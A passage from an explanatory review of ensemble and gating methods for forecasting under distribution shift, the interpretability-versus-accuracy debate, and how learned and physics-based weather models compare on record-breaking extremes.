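| Corrupted ImageNet pictures, ResNet-152 | 3.49 | 3.51 | 3.67 |

The gain on faces is very large, but a simpler method achieves about nine tenths of it. This method uses the same deviation signal to widen the network's stated uncertainty and has no fallback. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 85 percent of the time, about the same as TrustMix's 83 percent, but they were nearly seven times as wide on average, which would make them much less useful for planning.

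On the weather data, TrustMix was practically tied with its best rival, and its intervals were too narrow to be reliable. They contained the outcome 94 percent of the time on ordinary data and 85 percent on shifted data, compared with 89 percent for the network alone. Their average width hardly changed from ordinary to shifted data. The better log-likelihood probably came from avoiding a few very large errors, since those dominate the score.

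TrustMix did not improve likelihood on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that networks sort into categories. For the vision transformer, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.8 to 2.1 percentage points. For ResNet-152, an older type of network, that gap grew from 4.0 to 6.9 points and the likelihood got worse.

### How good the signal and the fallback are

TrustMix can help at the right moments only if the deviation signal tends to be higher when errors are larger. Ziomek and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when cases with higher signals always have worse scores and 0 when there is no such tendency. The correlation was 0.49 for faces, 0.39 for ImageNet with the vision transformer, 0.22 for weather and 0.08 for ship engines.

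All these correlations were statistically significant, but in large datasets even tiny correlations can be. If the signal and the score followed a joint bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that, of two randomly chosen cases, the one with the higher signal has the worse score about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a correlation of 0.49, the figure would be about 67 percent.

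A better signal didn't always bring a larger gain. ImageNet had one of the highest correlations but no gain in likelihood, apparently because the network never became worse than the fallback, even on very unusual pictures. On faces, the fallback was substantially better than the network at large deviations, so moving toward it helped. The ship-engine score improved more on ordinary data than on shifted data, which suggests that much of the gain there came from better general calibration.

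*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a reason why distances between features can be a weak signal of new conditions. They measure whether an input produces unusual features inside the network. An input from new conditions can produce ordinary features if the network has no feature that registers the change. These distances also can't detect a shift in how inputs relate to outcomes, such as the shift caused by paving a catchment.

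Ziomek and colleagues measured how much an imperfect fallback worsens predictions, using artificial functions of ten inputs for which they knew the ideal fallback. They trained on inputs between −1 and 1 and tested on inputs between −2 and 2. When the functions varied equally strongly everywhere, the network alone scored 18.99, TrustMix with its default fallback scored 1.44, and TrustMix with the ideal fallback scored 1.41. When the functions became flatter away from the training data, TrustMix scored 0.71 with the default fallback and 0.66 with the ideal one. The slightly wrong default fallback therefore made the scores only a little worse.

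A badly wrong fallback could make the score much worse. Suppose a river normally flows at 100 with a standard deviation of 40, and an extreme storm raises it to 300. A network that forecast 280, also with a standard deviation of 40, would score 4.7, where lower is better. The default fallback would score 17.1 because it always predicts normal flow. In a flood service, the gate would move the forecast toward normal flow just when the rainfall was most unusual. A soil-and-runoff model would be a much more sensible fallback. The formula allows one, but none of the experiments on real data used a fallback that varied with the input.

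### Setting robust weights in advance

A gate changes the weight for each input. The Robust Satisficing Ensemble instead chooses one set of weights that should hold up reasonably well under many possible shifts. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, applied it to classification, where a change in conditions can alter how common each class is. The user sets an acceptable expected error for ordinary conditions, τ, and the method looks for weights with the smallest κ such that

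**expected error ≤ τ + κ × distance from the usual mix of classes**

for every possible mix. They call κ the *fragility*. The error is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mix is unchanged. If a class normally makes up 15 percent of cases and then makes up all of them, the distance is ln(1/0.15) = 1.9. With τ = 0.7 and κ = 0.1, the expected error would be at most 0.89.

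The algorithm starts with some weights and finds each class's error. It then builds a harmful mix of classes by multiplying each class's usual share by e^(error/κ) and rescaling, so that classes with larger errors become more common. It adjusts the weights to do better on that mix and repeats the cycle until the weights settle.

The main test combined eight language models. Tasks included sorting movie reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive, and sorting questions into six types. Cetinkaya and colleagues gradually filled the test set with the class the models found hardest. The table shows accuracy with no shift and with only the hardest class.

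| Method | Reviews, no shift | Reviews, full shift | Questions, no shift | Questions, full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 48.0% | 36.3% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO (optimizes for the worst class) | 50.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% | 69.9% |
| Weights fitted to average error | 52.9% | 28.3% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| Equal weights | 52.1% | 25.1% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 48.8% | 35.2% | 70.6% | 70.0% |

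On the reviews, the robust weights were 4.9 points less accurate than ordinary fitted weights when nothing changed, and 8.0 points more accurate under the most extreme shift. If those were the only two possibilities, the robust weights would have higher expected accuracy only if the chance of the extreme shift was above 38 percent. For the questions, the break-even chance is about 16 percent. A single model, GPT-OSS-20B, was almost as robust on the reviews, but someone would have had to know in advance to choose it.

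The gains over ordinary fitting were smaller on shifts that the researchers didn't construct. For news headlines from later years, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 78.8 percent. For online comments labelled as toxic or not, it rose from 70.1 to 72.1 percent overall, and from 56.8 to 59.7 percent for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy.

Some of the lead may come from the settings. Cetinkaya and colleagues chose τ separately for each dataset, close to the highest value their algorithm could handle, which favors robustness. They kept the rival methods at fixed settings, mostly from the original papers. Their guarantee assumes that each class keeps the same kinds of cases and only the mix of classes changes. The method needs full probabilities from every model, and it doesn't apply directly to predicting a quantity such as river flow.

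### When trust should vary by region

Once some outcomes from the new conditions are available, a forecaster can check whether different models now work better for different cases. In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) trained five models on old data and then left them unchanged. The models were ridge regression (a linear model with shrunken coefficients), a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network and a nearest-neighbor method.

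Each test paired a dataset with one shift, such as from white wine to red, from one year's bicycle rentals to the next, or from incomes in California to those in Mississippi and West Virginia. The researchers took 512 labelled cases from the new conditions, grouped them by similarity of inputs into eight regions, and compared the best single set of weights with separate weights for each region.

Separate weights for each region always fit the data used to choose them at least as well as shared weights do. Zhou and Lin therefore compared the two on held-out data, using 205 of the labelled cases and three random splits into five folds. Their diagnostic is the average drop in squared error from using regional weights instead of shared ones. If it is positive, regional weights should improve predictions.

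Across 12 pairs, the rank correlation between this diagnostic and the actual gain on separate test data was 0.98, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.00. The diagnostic had the right sign in all ten pairs with a clear gain or loss. In two cases it was right where the researchers' expectations were wrong. For example, they expected little or no gain for emissions from a gas turbine, but that pair had the largest gain of all.

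| Measured on the labelled cases | Rank correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Cross-fitted diagnostic | 0.98 |
| How much the shift raised the average error | 0.66 |
| Same comparison without held-out folds | 0.36 |
| Disagreement between the models | 0.02 |

Disagreement between the models was almost useless for predicting whether regional weights would help. Two models can disagree everywhere while the same one is always closer to the truth, in which case a single weight is enough. This result doesn't rule out using disagreement to detect that something has changed.

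The correlation of 0.98 is probably somewhat too high. The researchers used five of the 12 pairs to develop the method, although they finalized it before testing the other seven. Adding four later pairs lowered the correlation to 0.83, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. In one of the four, the diagnostic had the wrong sign. In another, on the popularity of news articles, it was slightly below zero while regional weights caused an enormous loss.

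Zhou and Lin also ran a simulation to test when regional weights help. They damaged the models' predictions and separately controlled whether the direction of the damage varied between regions and whether they left one model undamaged in each region. Neither condition alone produced a gain. When both held and the undamaged model differed between regions, squared error fell by 0.091 times the outcome's variance. Almost none of the possible gain was achievable with 64 labelled cases, and the achievable gain became substantial only between 128 and 256 cases.

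### A gate that has to justify each change

A good average diagnostic doesn't protect against one disastrous deployment, so Zhou and Lin added a separate test. They fitted the best fixed blend and six alternatives on 215 new cases. Among the alternatives were regional weights, a neural gate, and a fixed combination with an added constant and no limits on its weights. On another 92 cases, they calculated how much each alternative reduced the squared error compared with the fixed blend. They took the best alternative and used it only if

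**average improvement − 2.42 × (standard deviation of the improvements / √92) > 0**

The factor of 2.42 accounts for picking the best of six. If the improvements have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average improvement must exceed 0.126.

The final test used four new datasets, with three runs on each. In ten of the 12 runs, the gate kept the fixed blend, so the selected method matched it automatically. In the other two, both on bicycle rentals in Seoul, the gate approved weights that varied smoothly with the inputs, which cut the squared error by 11 and 16 percent. The selected method therefore never did worse than the fixed blend, but two successes are weak evidence that the gate's approvals are usually right.

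The evidence for the gate's rejections is stronger. Each of the 12 runs had six alternatives, and 40 of those 72 would have increased the error. In one run on the news data, the smoothly varying weights had more than 30 times the error of the fixed blend, and the gate rejected them without needing information about why they failed.

In an earlier set of 36 runs on the original 12 pairs, the gate approved a change in 22. The fixed combination with an added constant won 11 of these. It corrects the forecast's overall level and scale but keeps the same weights in every case. Regional weights won only once. A forecaster facing a new regime should therefore try a simple correction before building a gate that varies by region.

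The regional weights already included some shrinkage toward the overall weights. In a region with n cases, the region's own weights had a share of n/(n + 10) and the overall weights had the rest, which is the credibility formula with K = 10. With 215 cases in eight equal regions, the regional share would be about 73 percent. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) shrinks the weights more when combining forecasts of events, and gives the two sets equal shares after 50 resolved questions.

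More cases won't help if they all come from one episode. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a forecasting system that could set its weights by economic regime and was tested on housing data. Eight weeks ahead, the error was 4.468 percent with or without regimes. At 13 weeks, it was 6.987 percent with them and 6.826 percent without. The sample contained only one substantial period of rising interest rates, so the regimes mostly just distinguished different years.

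### Training a new model on the old ones

A forecaster with thousands of outcomes from the new conditions can train another model on top of the existing ones. Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026) call their version Frontier Learning in *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*. It joins the internal features of every model the forecaster can open, and only the predictions of the others, into one list. It then fits a linear or logistic regression with shrinkage to the new outcomes, using that list as the inputs.

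The experiments compared Frontier Learning with each of its component models: one trained on old data and used unchanged, one trained on old data and then adjusted on new data, and one trained only on new data. In a simulation with 30 inputs, the old model used the first 15 and the others used the last 15. The best single model had a squared error of 0.836, and Frontier Learning had 0.089. When every model used all 30 inputs, the best single model had an error of 0.061 and Frontier Learning had 0.056.

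The simulation's design nearly guaranteed the large gain, because the outcome depended on all 30 inputs and each model could explain only about half of the variation. The simulation also had no regime shift in the sense used here, since the inputs followed the same distribution in both datasets and the outcome depended on them in the same way.

The gains on real data were modest. Accuracy at recognizing objects in paintings rose from 68.17 percent for the best single model to 69.55 percent. Another test predicted deaths in a cardiovascular intensive care unit, partly with models trained on other units. Because about 3.8 percent of the patients died, the main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking score that suits rare outcomes. It rose from 0.649 to 0.664, a gain of less than half the standard deviation between repeated runs. But the chance of ranking a patient who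 died above one who survived fell from 96.2 to 94.5 percent.

Dong and colleagues show that their method can match any component on the training data, but they note that this doesn't guarantee a lower error on new cases. They didn't compare it with ordinary stacking of the same models' predictions, so it is unclear whether using internal features improves on a plain blend.

### What each method needs

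| Method | Labelled cases from new conditions | Deviation signal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMix | None | Yes | A distribution the user chooses |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | None | No | None; the weights stay fixed |
| Zhou and Lin's gate | 307, plus 205 for the diagnostic | No | The best fixed blend |
| Frontier Learning | Thousands in its tests | No | None |

On the first day of a new regime, a forecaster can use only methods that need no new labels, and these rely on assumptions instead. TrustMix assumes that unusual inputs come with large errors, and the Robust Satisficing Ensemble assumes that only the mix of classes changes. Neither assumption covers the paved catchment, where familiar rainfall now produces a different flow.

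Zhou and Lin's gate could detect that change because it compares forecasts with new outcomes. A service that forecasts daily would need most of a year to collect 307 outcomes, and longer to collect 307 independent ones. For extreme storms, it might never have enough. A forecaster could start with a deviation gate and use outcomes as they accumulate to decide whether to keep it, although none of these experiments tested that sequence.

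The methods also differ in how they use a trusted simple model. TrustMix can keep it intact as the fallback, and a fixed blend leaves it available for separate use. Frontier Learning uses the simple model's forecast as one input alongside hundreds of internal features, so the final prediction is hard to trace even though the last step is a linear formula.

### Shifts chosen by researchers

Benchmarks measure what happens after a shift, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how likely one is, because the researchers choose how much of the test data to change and how severely. The ImageNet tests used the highest level of corruption, and the movie-review test ended with only the hardest class.

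The choice of models can also affect the results. In another experiment, Cetinkaya and colleagues asked language models to find a letter hidden in a long sequence, first at the end and then in the middle. Gemma-3-12B, one of their usual eight models, handled the change unusually well, so they replaced it to make the test harder for the ensemble. Their method then scored 86.7 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for ordinary fitted weights. This is a fair way to study how blending works, but a real user would have kept Gemma. Zhou and Lin recorded their datasets and rules before each new round of tests to guard against selective reporting, though they still chose the datasets themselves.

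These experiments also rarely compare one interpretable model with one opaque model. The Robust Satisficing Ensemble combined eight opaque language models. Zhou and Lin included ridge regression among their five models but studied the five together. On real data, TrustMix fell back only on fixed distributions that ignored the input.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) is closer to the forecaster's problem. It pairs an interpretable model with an opaque one and uses a gate that selects between them based only on the input. It aims to find the cases where the interpretable model can safely replace the opaque one, which also saves computing time.

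*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar pairing, in which a small decision tree predicts the cases it can handle and passes the rest to an opaque model. The paper identifies a danger in this pairing, because in some tests the opaque model's error on the cases it received was more than ten times the tree's error on the cases it kept. Some of that difference is expected, since the opaque model gets the hard cases.

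But overfitting can make the problem worse. If the opaque model has fit random quirks in part of the training data, it looks unusually accurate there and the tree can't match it, so the gate sends it cases from that region. The tenfold difference compares errors on different cases, so it doesn't show that the tree would have done better on the cases sent to the opaque model. To find out, a forecaster would have to score both models on new cases from that region.

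## Whether an interpretable model deserves extra weight

A forecaster can measure two models' accuracy on held-out data and fit a weight to the results. Some forecasters would then give one model extra weight just because they can read it. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this makes sense. Much of the argument is over two factual questions: how much accuracy a readable model gives up, and what people can do with it that they can't do with an opaque one.

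### Breiman and Rudin

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) made the best-known case for judging models by how well they predict new cases. He compared decision trees, which a person can follow, with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees in a way nobody can follow. The forest had the lower error rate on all ten datasets. In recognizing letters of the alphabet, its error rate was 3.4 percent, against 12.4 percent for a single tree. On a diabetes dataset the rates were closer, at 24.2 percent for the forest and 25.3 percent for the tree.

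Breiman also argued that a readable model can mislead its readers. In one dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 died, so predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression lowered this to 17.4 percent and a random forest to 12.3 percent. The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 percent of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then scrambled the forest's inputs one at a time to see which ones it relied on. This pointed to variables 12 and 17, and a forest with either one alone had an error rate of 14.3 percent.

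In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretability always reduces accuracy, particularly when the data has meaningful variables. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them improved performance much more.

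Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model using age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries on each form, so if people mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one mistake.

Rudin also opposes using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simpler model matches the opaque one in 90 percent of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent. Even where the two match, they may use different variables.

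Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. This rule is mild because it uses interpretability only as a tie-breaker and doesn't require accepting less accuracy. The grid project supports building an interpretable model more than it supports forecasting with one, since the corrected data would probably have helped an opaque model too.

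David Cox's reply, printed with Breiman's article, is more useful for deciding how much extra weight an interpretable model deserves. Cox accepted that a purely empirical model is sometimes better when new cases resemble the data, and gave real-time flood forecasting as a probable example. But many predictions concern quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10 percent fewer X-rays. Cox thought these become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind his preferred methods assumes all cases come from the same distribution.

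### How large the accuracy gap is

Recent benchmarks allow a broader comparison than Breiman or Rudin had. They rate models with Elo, the chess rating system. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 91 percent of the time.

*TabArena* (2025) used this system to compare linear models with boosted trees. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives newer ratings from the same benchmark, including one for TabFM, a foundation model pretrained on many other tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets include tests on unseen groups and later periods.

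| Benchmark | Opaque model | Its rating | Linear model's rating | Opaque model's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, 2025 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 919 | 97% |
| TabArena, 2026 | TabFM (foundation model) | 1,883 | 1,033 | 99% |
| BeyondArena classification, 2026 | CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,169 | 949 | 78% |

Elo reflects how often a model wins but not by how much. TabArena also compares each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 30.6 percent lower than the linear model's and 8.3 percent lower than LightGBM's.

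That gap is far larger than the 1 percent in Rudin's grid project. But the benchmarks use fixed datasets, and a linear model is one of the simplest interpretable models. An analyst who reworked the variables, as Rudin recommends, might close part of the gap.

In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) tested small decision trees and rule lists on four datasets. The best of these was less accurate than the best opaque model by 1.2 percentage points for income, 1.8 for juvenile delinquency, 2.3 for police frisks and 9.6 for whether drivers would accept a coupon. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model evidently depends a great deal on the problem, so a forecaster has to measure it each time.

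The opaque model's lead is smallest on BeyondArena, which would make sense if opaque models' advantage shrinks over time. However, these ratings combine the tests on later periods with all the others, and the two benchmarks use different datasets, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference comes from time.

### Gains that drift can erase

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) argues that small benchmark leads often disappear in practice. A simple model captures the largest patterns, and a complex one adds progressively finer details, which are the most likely to change before anyone uses the model.

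Hand took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal classification method, with the best published result for each. The linear method achieved between 85 and 100 percent of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class. This measure makes the gap look small. On one image dataset, the linear method achieved 91 percent of the possible improvement but made almost six times as many errors as the best method (8.3 percent against 1.4 percent).

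Hand's evidence on drift came from a British bank's personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He trained a decision tree and a linear model on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later ones. The tree's errors cost less at first, but its lead was fading by around the 40,000th customer. Each loan ran for two years, so the bank would have had to wait that long to learn how its first customers turned out. By then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree's lead would already have been fading when the bank began using it.

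The bank could also change its definition of default, for example from three months of missed payments to four when the economy changed. A model tuned closely to the first definition would have learned some details that no longer mattered.

This evidence comes from one dataset and one fairly basic tree. In the Norwegian flood study, the neural network kept its lead in nearly all catchments when tested on years outside its training period. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that classifiers had improved substantially and accepted that reading zip codes is different because the task probably changes little over time.

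Even where Hand is right, his argument supports only a limited change in the weight. If drift removes the opaque model's advantage entirely, the best weight for two unbiased models is one half. Giving the opaque model less than half requires a reason to think it will become worse than the simple one.

### What understanding can add

A person who can read a model can sometimes tell which of its assumptions will fail, and whether its predictions will then be too high or too low. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a linear regression that added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. The researchers wanted to show people some apartments that the model would price badly, so they invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They could see that the model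 would greatly overprice it without needing any sales of such apartments.

Reading a model can also reveal an error before any outcome does. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that accuracy tests can miss such errors. Suppose two flood models are identical except that one gives a large weight to a fault code from a rain gauge, and the code is zero throughout the test data. Both models make the same predictions on every test case, so no score calculated from those predictions, including accuracy and calibration, can tell them apart. Their forecasts differ only when the gauge fails, but anyone who reads the weights can see the difference before then.

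The proof shows that such pairs exist, not that they are common. Forecasters could also find the problem by feeding the opaque model an invented fault code, if they think of it, or by watching for unusual inputs once the model is in use. In a test on climate texts, Shakhovska and colleagues used a monitor that needed only unlabelled inputs. Its signal had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's later errors.

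Understanding a model also gives a forecaster some idea of how it will behave outside its data, which can greatly change the best weight. In the running example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shift. After a shift, the simple model would have a bias of 1, and the opaque model would have a bias of either 3 or 10, with equal probability. The best weight on the opaque model is then 0.36. If someone could inspect it and rule out the larger bias, the best weight would rise to 0.75.

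A model therefore shouldn't get extra weight just for being readable. Reading a model can change the errors a forecaster should expect from it, and sometimes that is a reason to give it less weight. For example, a hydrologist who knows that a model's soil settings predate the paving in its catchment should rely on that model less.

Inspecting an opaque model in this way requires access to its weights or other internals. People who use a model only through a vendor's service don't have that access, so Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits by the vendor or an outside evaluator.

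### Familiarity is different

People can use a model for years without understanding it. Rudin points out that COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may be comfortable with them without realizing that the seriousness of the crime has to be considered separately.

People who have used a model for a long time learn its usual errors, but a weight fitted to past errors already accounts for them. Adding more weight because the model is familiar would count the same evidence twice. A better test of understanding is to ask users, before they run the model, what it will predict for an unusual input and why.

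### Whether people notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a test of this kind in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from the linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with two variables were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw an eight-variable model without its formula. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

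The one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment was a test of whether people could correct an obvious mistake. The table gives effects in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Worse by about 0.2 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | Worse by about 0.3 |
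| 3. People made their own estimates first | 1,000 | No significant difference |
| 4. No warning | 397 | Worse by about 0.4 |
| 4. Warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | No significant difference |

The researchers think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates away from the model's by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as much as hiding the formula did. A deviation signal could trigger the same warning for an opaque model.

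The participants were members of the public doing a short task for $2.50 or less, so hydrologists or actuaries might do better. Still, the formula helped the researchers, who were searching for failures, and hindered people making routine estimates. An organization should give readability little weight unless someone is assigned to inspect the model.

### Letting each model take some of the cases

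A forecaster can also use the readable model only where it does well enough and the opaque one for the remaining cases. In Wang and Lin's version, a short list of rules makes the prediction for any case that meets one of them, and the opaque model predicts the rest.

For juvenile delinquency, two rules with a total of seven conditions handled 80 percent of the test cases. Overall accuracy was 90.6 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for boosted trees alone. The difference is only one or two people out of about 800 test cases, so the rules didn't reduce accuracy, but the gain is too small to show that they improved it. For income, two rules handled 72 percent of cases, and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 85.0 percent. On the coupon and police datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases.

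Pisztora and Li (2024), in *Learning Performance Maximizing Ensembles with Explainability Guarantees*, train both models on all the data and then choose which cases each should handle. They rank the training cases in this order:

1. Only the readable model is right.
2. Both models are right.
3. Both models are wrong.
4. Only the opaque model is right.

A third model learns to predict where a new case falls in this ranking. The user chooses what share of cases the readable model handles, starting from the top of the ranking.

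Pisztora and Li tested this on 31 datasets and summarize the result as maintaining performance while explaining 74 percent of cases on average. In their detailed results, however, 74 percent is the share of settings at which the combination did at least as well as the better single model. The settings ranged from the readable model handling no cases to handling all of them. Accuracy was highest, on average, when the readable model handled 64 percent of cases. At 94 percent, performance was typically still within 5 percent of the better single model's.

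At about two thirds of the settings, the method didn't need the learned ranking. It used a simpler rule, which gives the readable model the cases where the two models' predictions are closest. This works because it hardly matters which model makes those predictions. But the opaque model still has to run on every case, and it decides the ones where the models disagree most. If a hospital used this rule, patients would get a readable reason only when the models' predictions were close.

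Proactive routing, a more recent approach described with the controlled experiments, sends only some cases to the opaque model. The opaque model still makes the predictions for those cases, so a forecaster needs separate evidence that it is accurate on them.

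## The record of weather forecasting

Few fields have as much evidence as weather forecasting about when to rely on an opaque model. Weather services run physics-based and learned models side by side every day. Both forecast the same temperatures, winds and pressures, and the outcomes are known within days, whereas Hand's bank had to wait two years to learn how its first loans turned out. Public archives keep old forecasts from both kinds of model on a common grid, so researchers can rerun a comparison with a different score.

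In weather forecasting, the trusted model is complex. The main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres wide on 137 levels and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Nobody could check such a forecast by hand, but meteorologists know which equations it solves and where its approximations are weak, for example in the shallow layer of cold air that forms near the ground on still nights.

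The learned models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather, but they still depend on physics-based systems. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most of them train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Most also start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere. An error in that estimate affects both the learned and the physics-based forecasts, so their errors are more correlated and blending the forecasts is less useful.

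### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, went into operation in February 2025. A second version followed in July that produces an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or internal randomness. The share of forecasts that predict an event serves as the event's probability. ECMWF reports that both versions beat their physics-based counterparts on most measures, near the ground and higher up. The ensemble version scored up to 25 percent better than the physics-based ensemble, but it scored worse for temperature at 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres up.

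An upgrade to ECMWF's physics-based system soon exposed a fault in AIFS. Slides from ECMWF (2026) describe "rain pox", blobs of rain that AIFS forecast far from any real weather system. AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall, and the upgrade changed the soil-moisture values it started from. Its good scores in the months before the upgrade had not revealed the fault because those values had stayed in their usual range. The developers corrected the values and retrained the model with less emphasis on soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly.

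Before its next upgrade, ECMWF retrained AIFS on data from the new physics-based system. The retrained version still seemed worse than the old one in the Arctic, and ECMWF suspects it had too few training examples of winter sea ice. But the two versions had started from different estimates of the atmosphere. When both started from the new estimate, the retrained version did better, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*.

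The US weather agency, NOAA, began operating its own learned models in December 2025. One of them, AIGFS, is a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own data, and it makes a single forecast. It needs about 0.3 percent of the computing power that NOAA's physics-based model uses, according to Particle.news' *NOAA Deploys AI Weather Models, Including First Hybrid Ensemble*. NOAA's *Change Log* reports much better hurricane track forecasts from AIGFS and lists training changes made specifically to improve its forecasts of hurricane intensity.

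AIGEFS, the ensemble version, has 31 members. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that it uses 9 percent of the computing power of the physics-based ensemble and has comparable skill, but insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in early results it extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

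Average scores like these are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts unprecedented weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts directly in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each patch of land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and counted later values beyond those limits as records. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. That is a large sample, but heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the cases they examined.

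The physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), while Pangu-Weather did not. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

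The learned models mostly underestimated how extreme records would be, forecasting heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and they also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft upper limit. HRES's errors grew much less with this margin for heat and wind records, and hardly at all for cold records.

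Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI weather forecasts and was not involved in the research, pointed out that the three learned models are from an older generation.

### Counting the false alarms

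A score computed only on days when a record was broken doesn't penalise a model for forecasting records that never happen. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and also ran tests that count false alarms, and HRES did better on those too. Zhang then joined a team that studied the problem more closely. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models on forecasts from 2022. The next table converts its rates for heat records into counts.

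| Model | Forecast correctly, per 100 records | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora, about twice as many, but raised 88 more false alarms, nearly nine times as many. HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible when the record is a deadly heatwave, but less so for a power company that pays for reserve capacity after every warning.

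The models' ranking depended on the score used. HRES did best when Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on record days. At longer lead times, it did worst on a score that covers all days and emphasises values beyond the record. This score may favour the learned models, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When Biegert and colleagues assessed informativeness separately from calibration, the models were about equally informative, except for Pangu-Weather, which was less informative.

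Much of the difference comes from what each model is designed to forecast. Suppose that, a few days ahead, there is a 30 percent chance of 42°C and a 70 percent chance of 36°C, and the record is 40°C. A network trained on squared error learns to forecast the average, 37.8°C, so it never predicts a record in such cases. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather. If its simulation reaches 42°C in 30 percent of such cases, it will correctly predict some of the records.

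But this can't fully explain why HRES had smaller squared errors on record days, because with the same information, the average forecast does better even on those days. When the temperature reaches 42°C, the average forecast is always 4.2 degrees too low, a squared error of 17.6. The single simulation is exactly right 30 percent of the time and 6 degrees too low otherwise, so its squared error averages 25.2.

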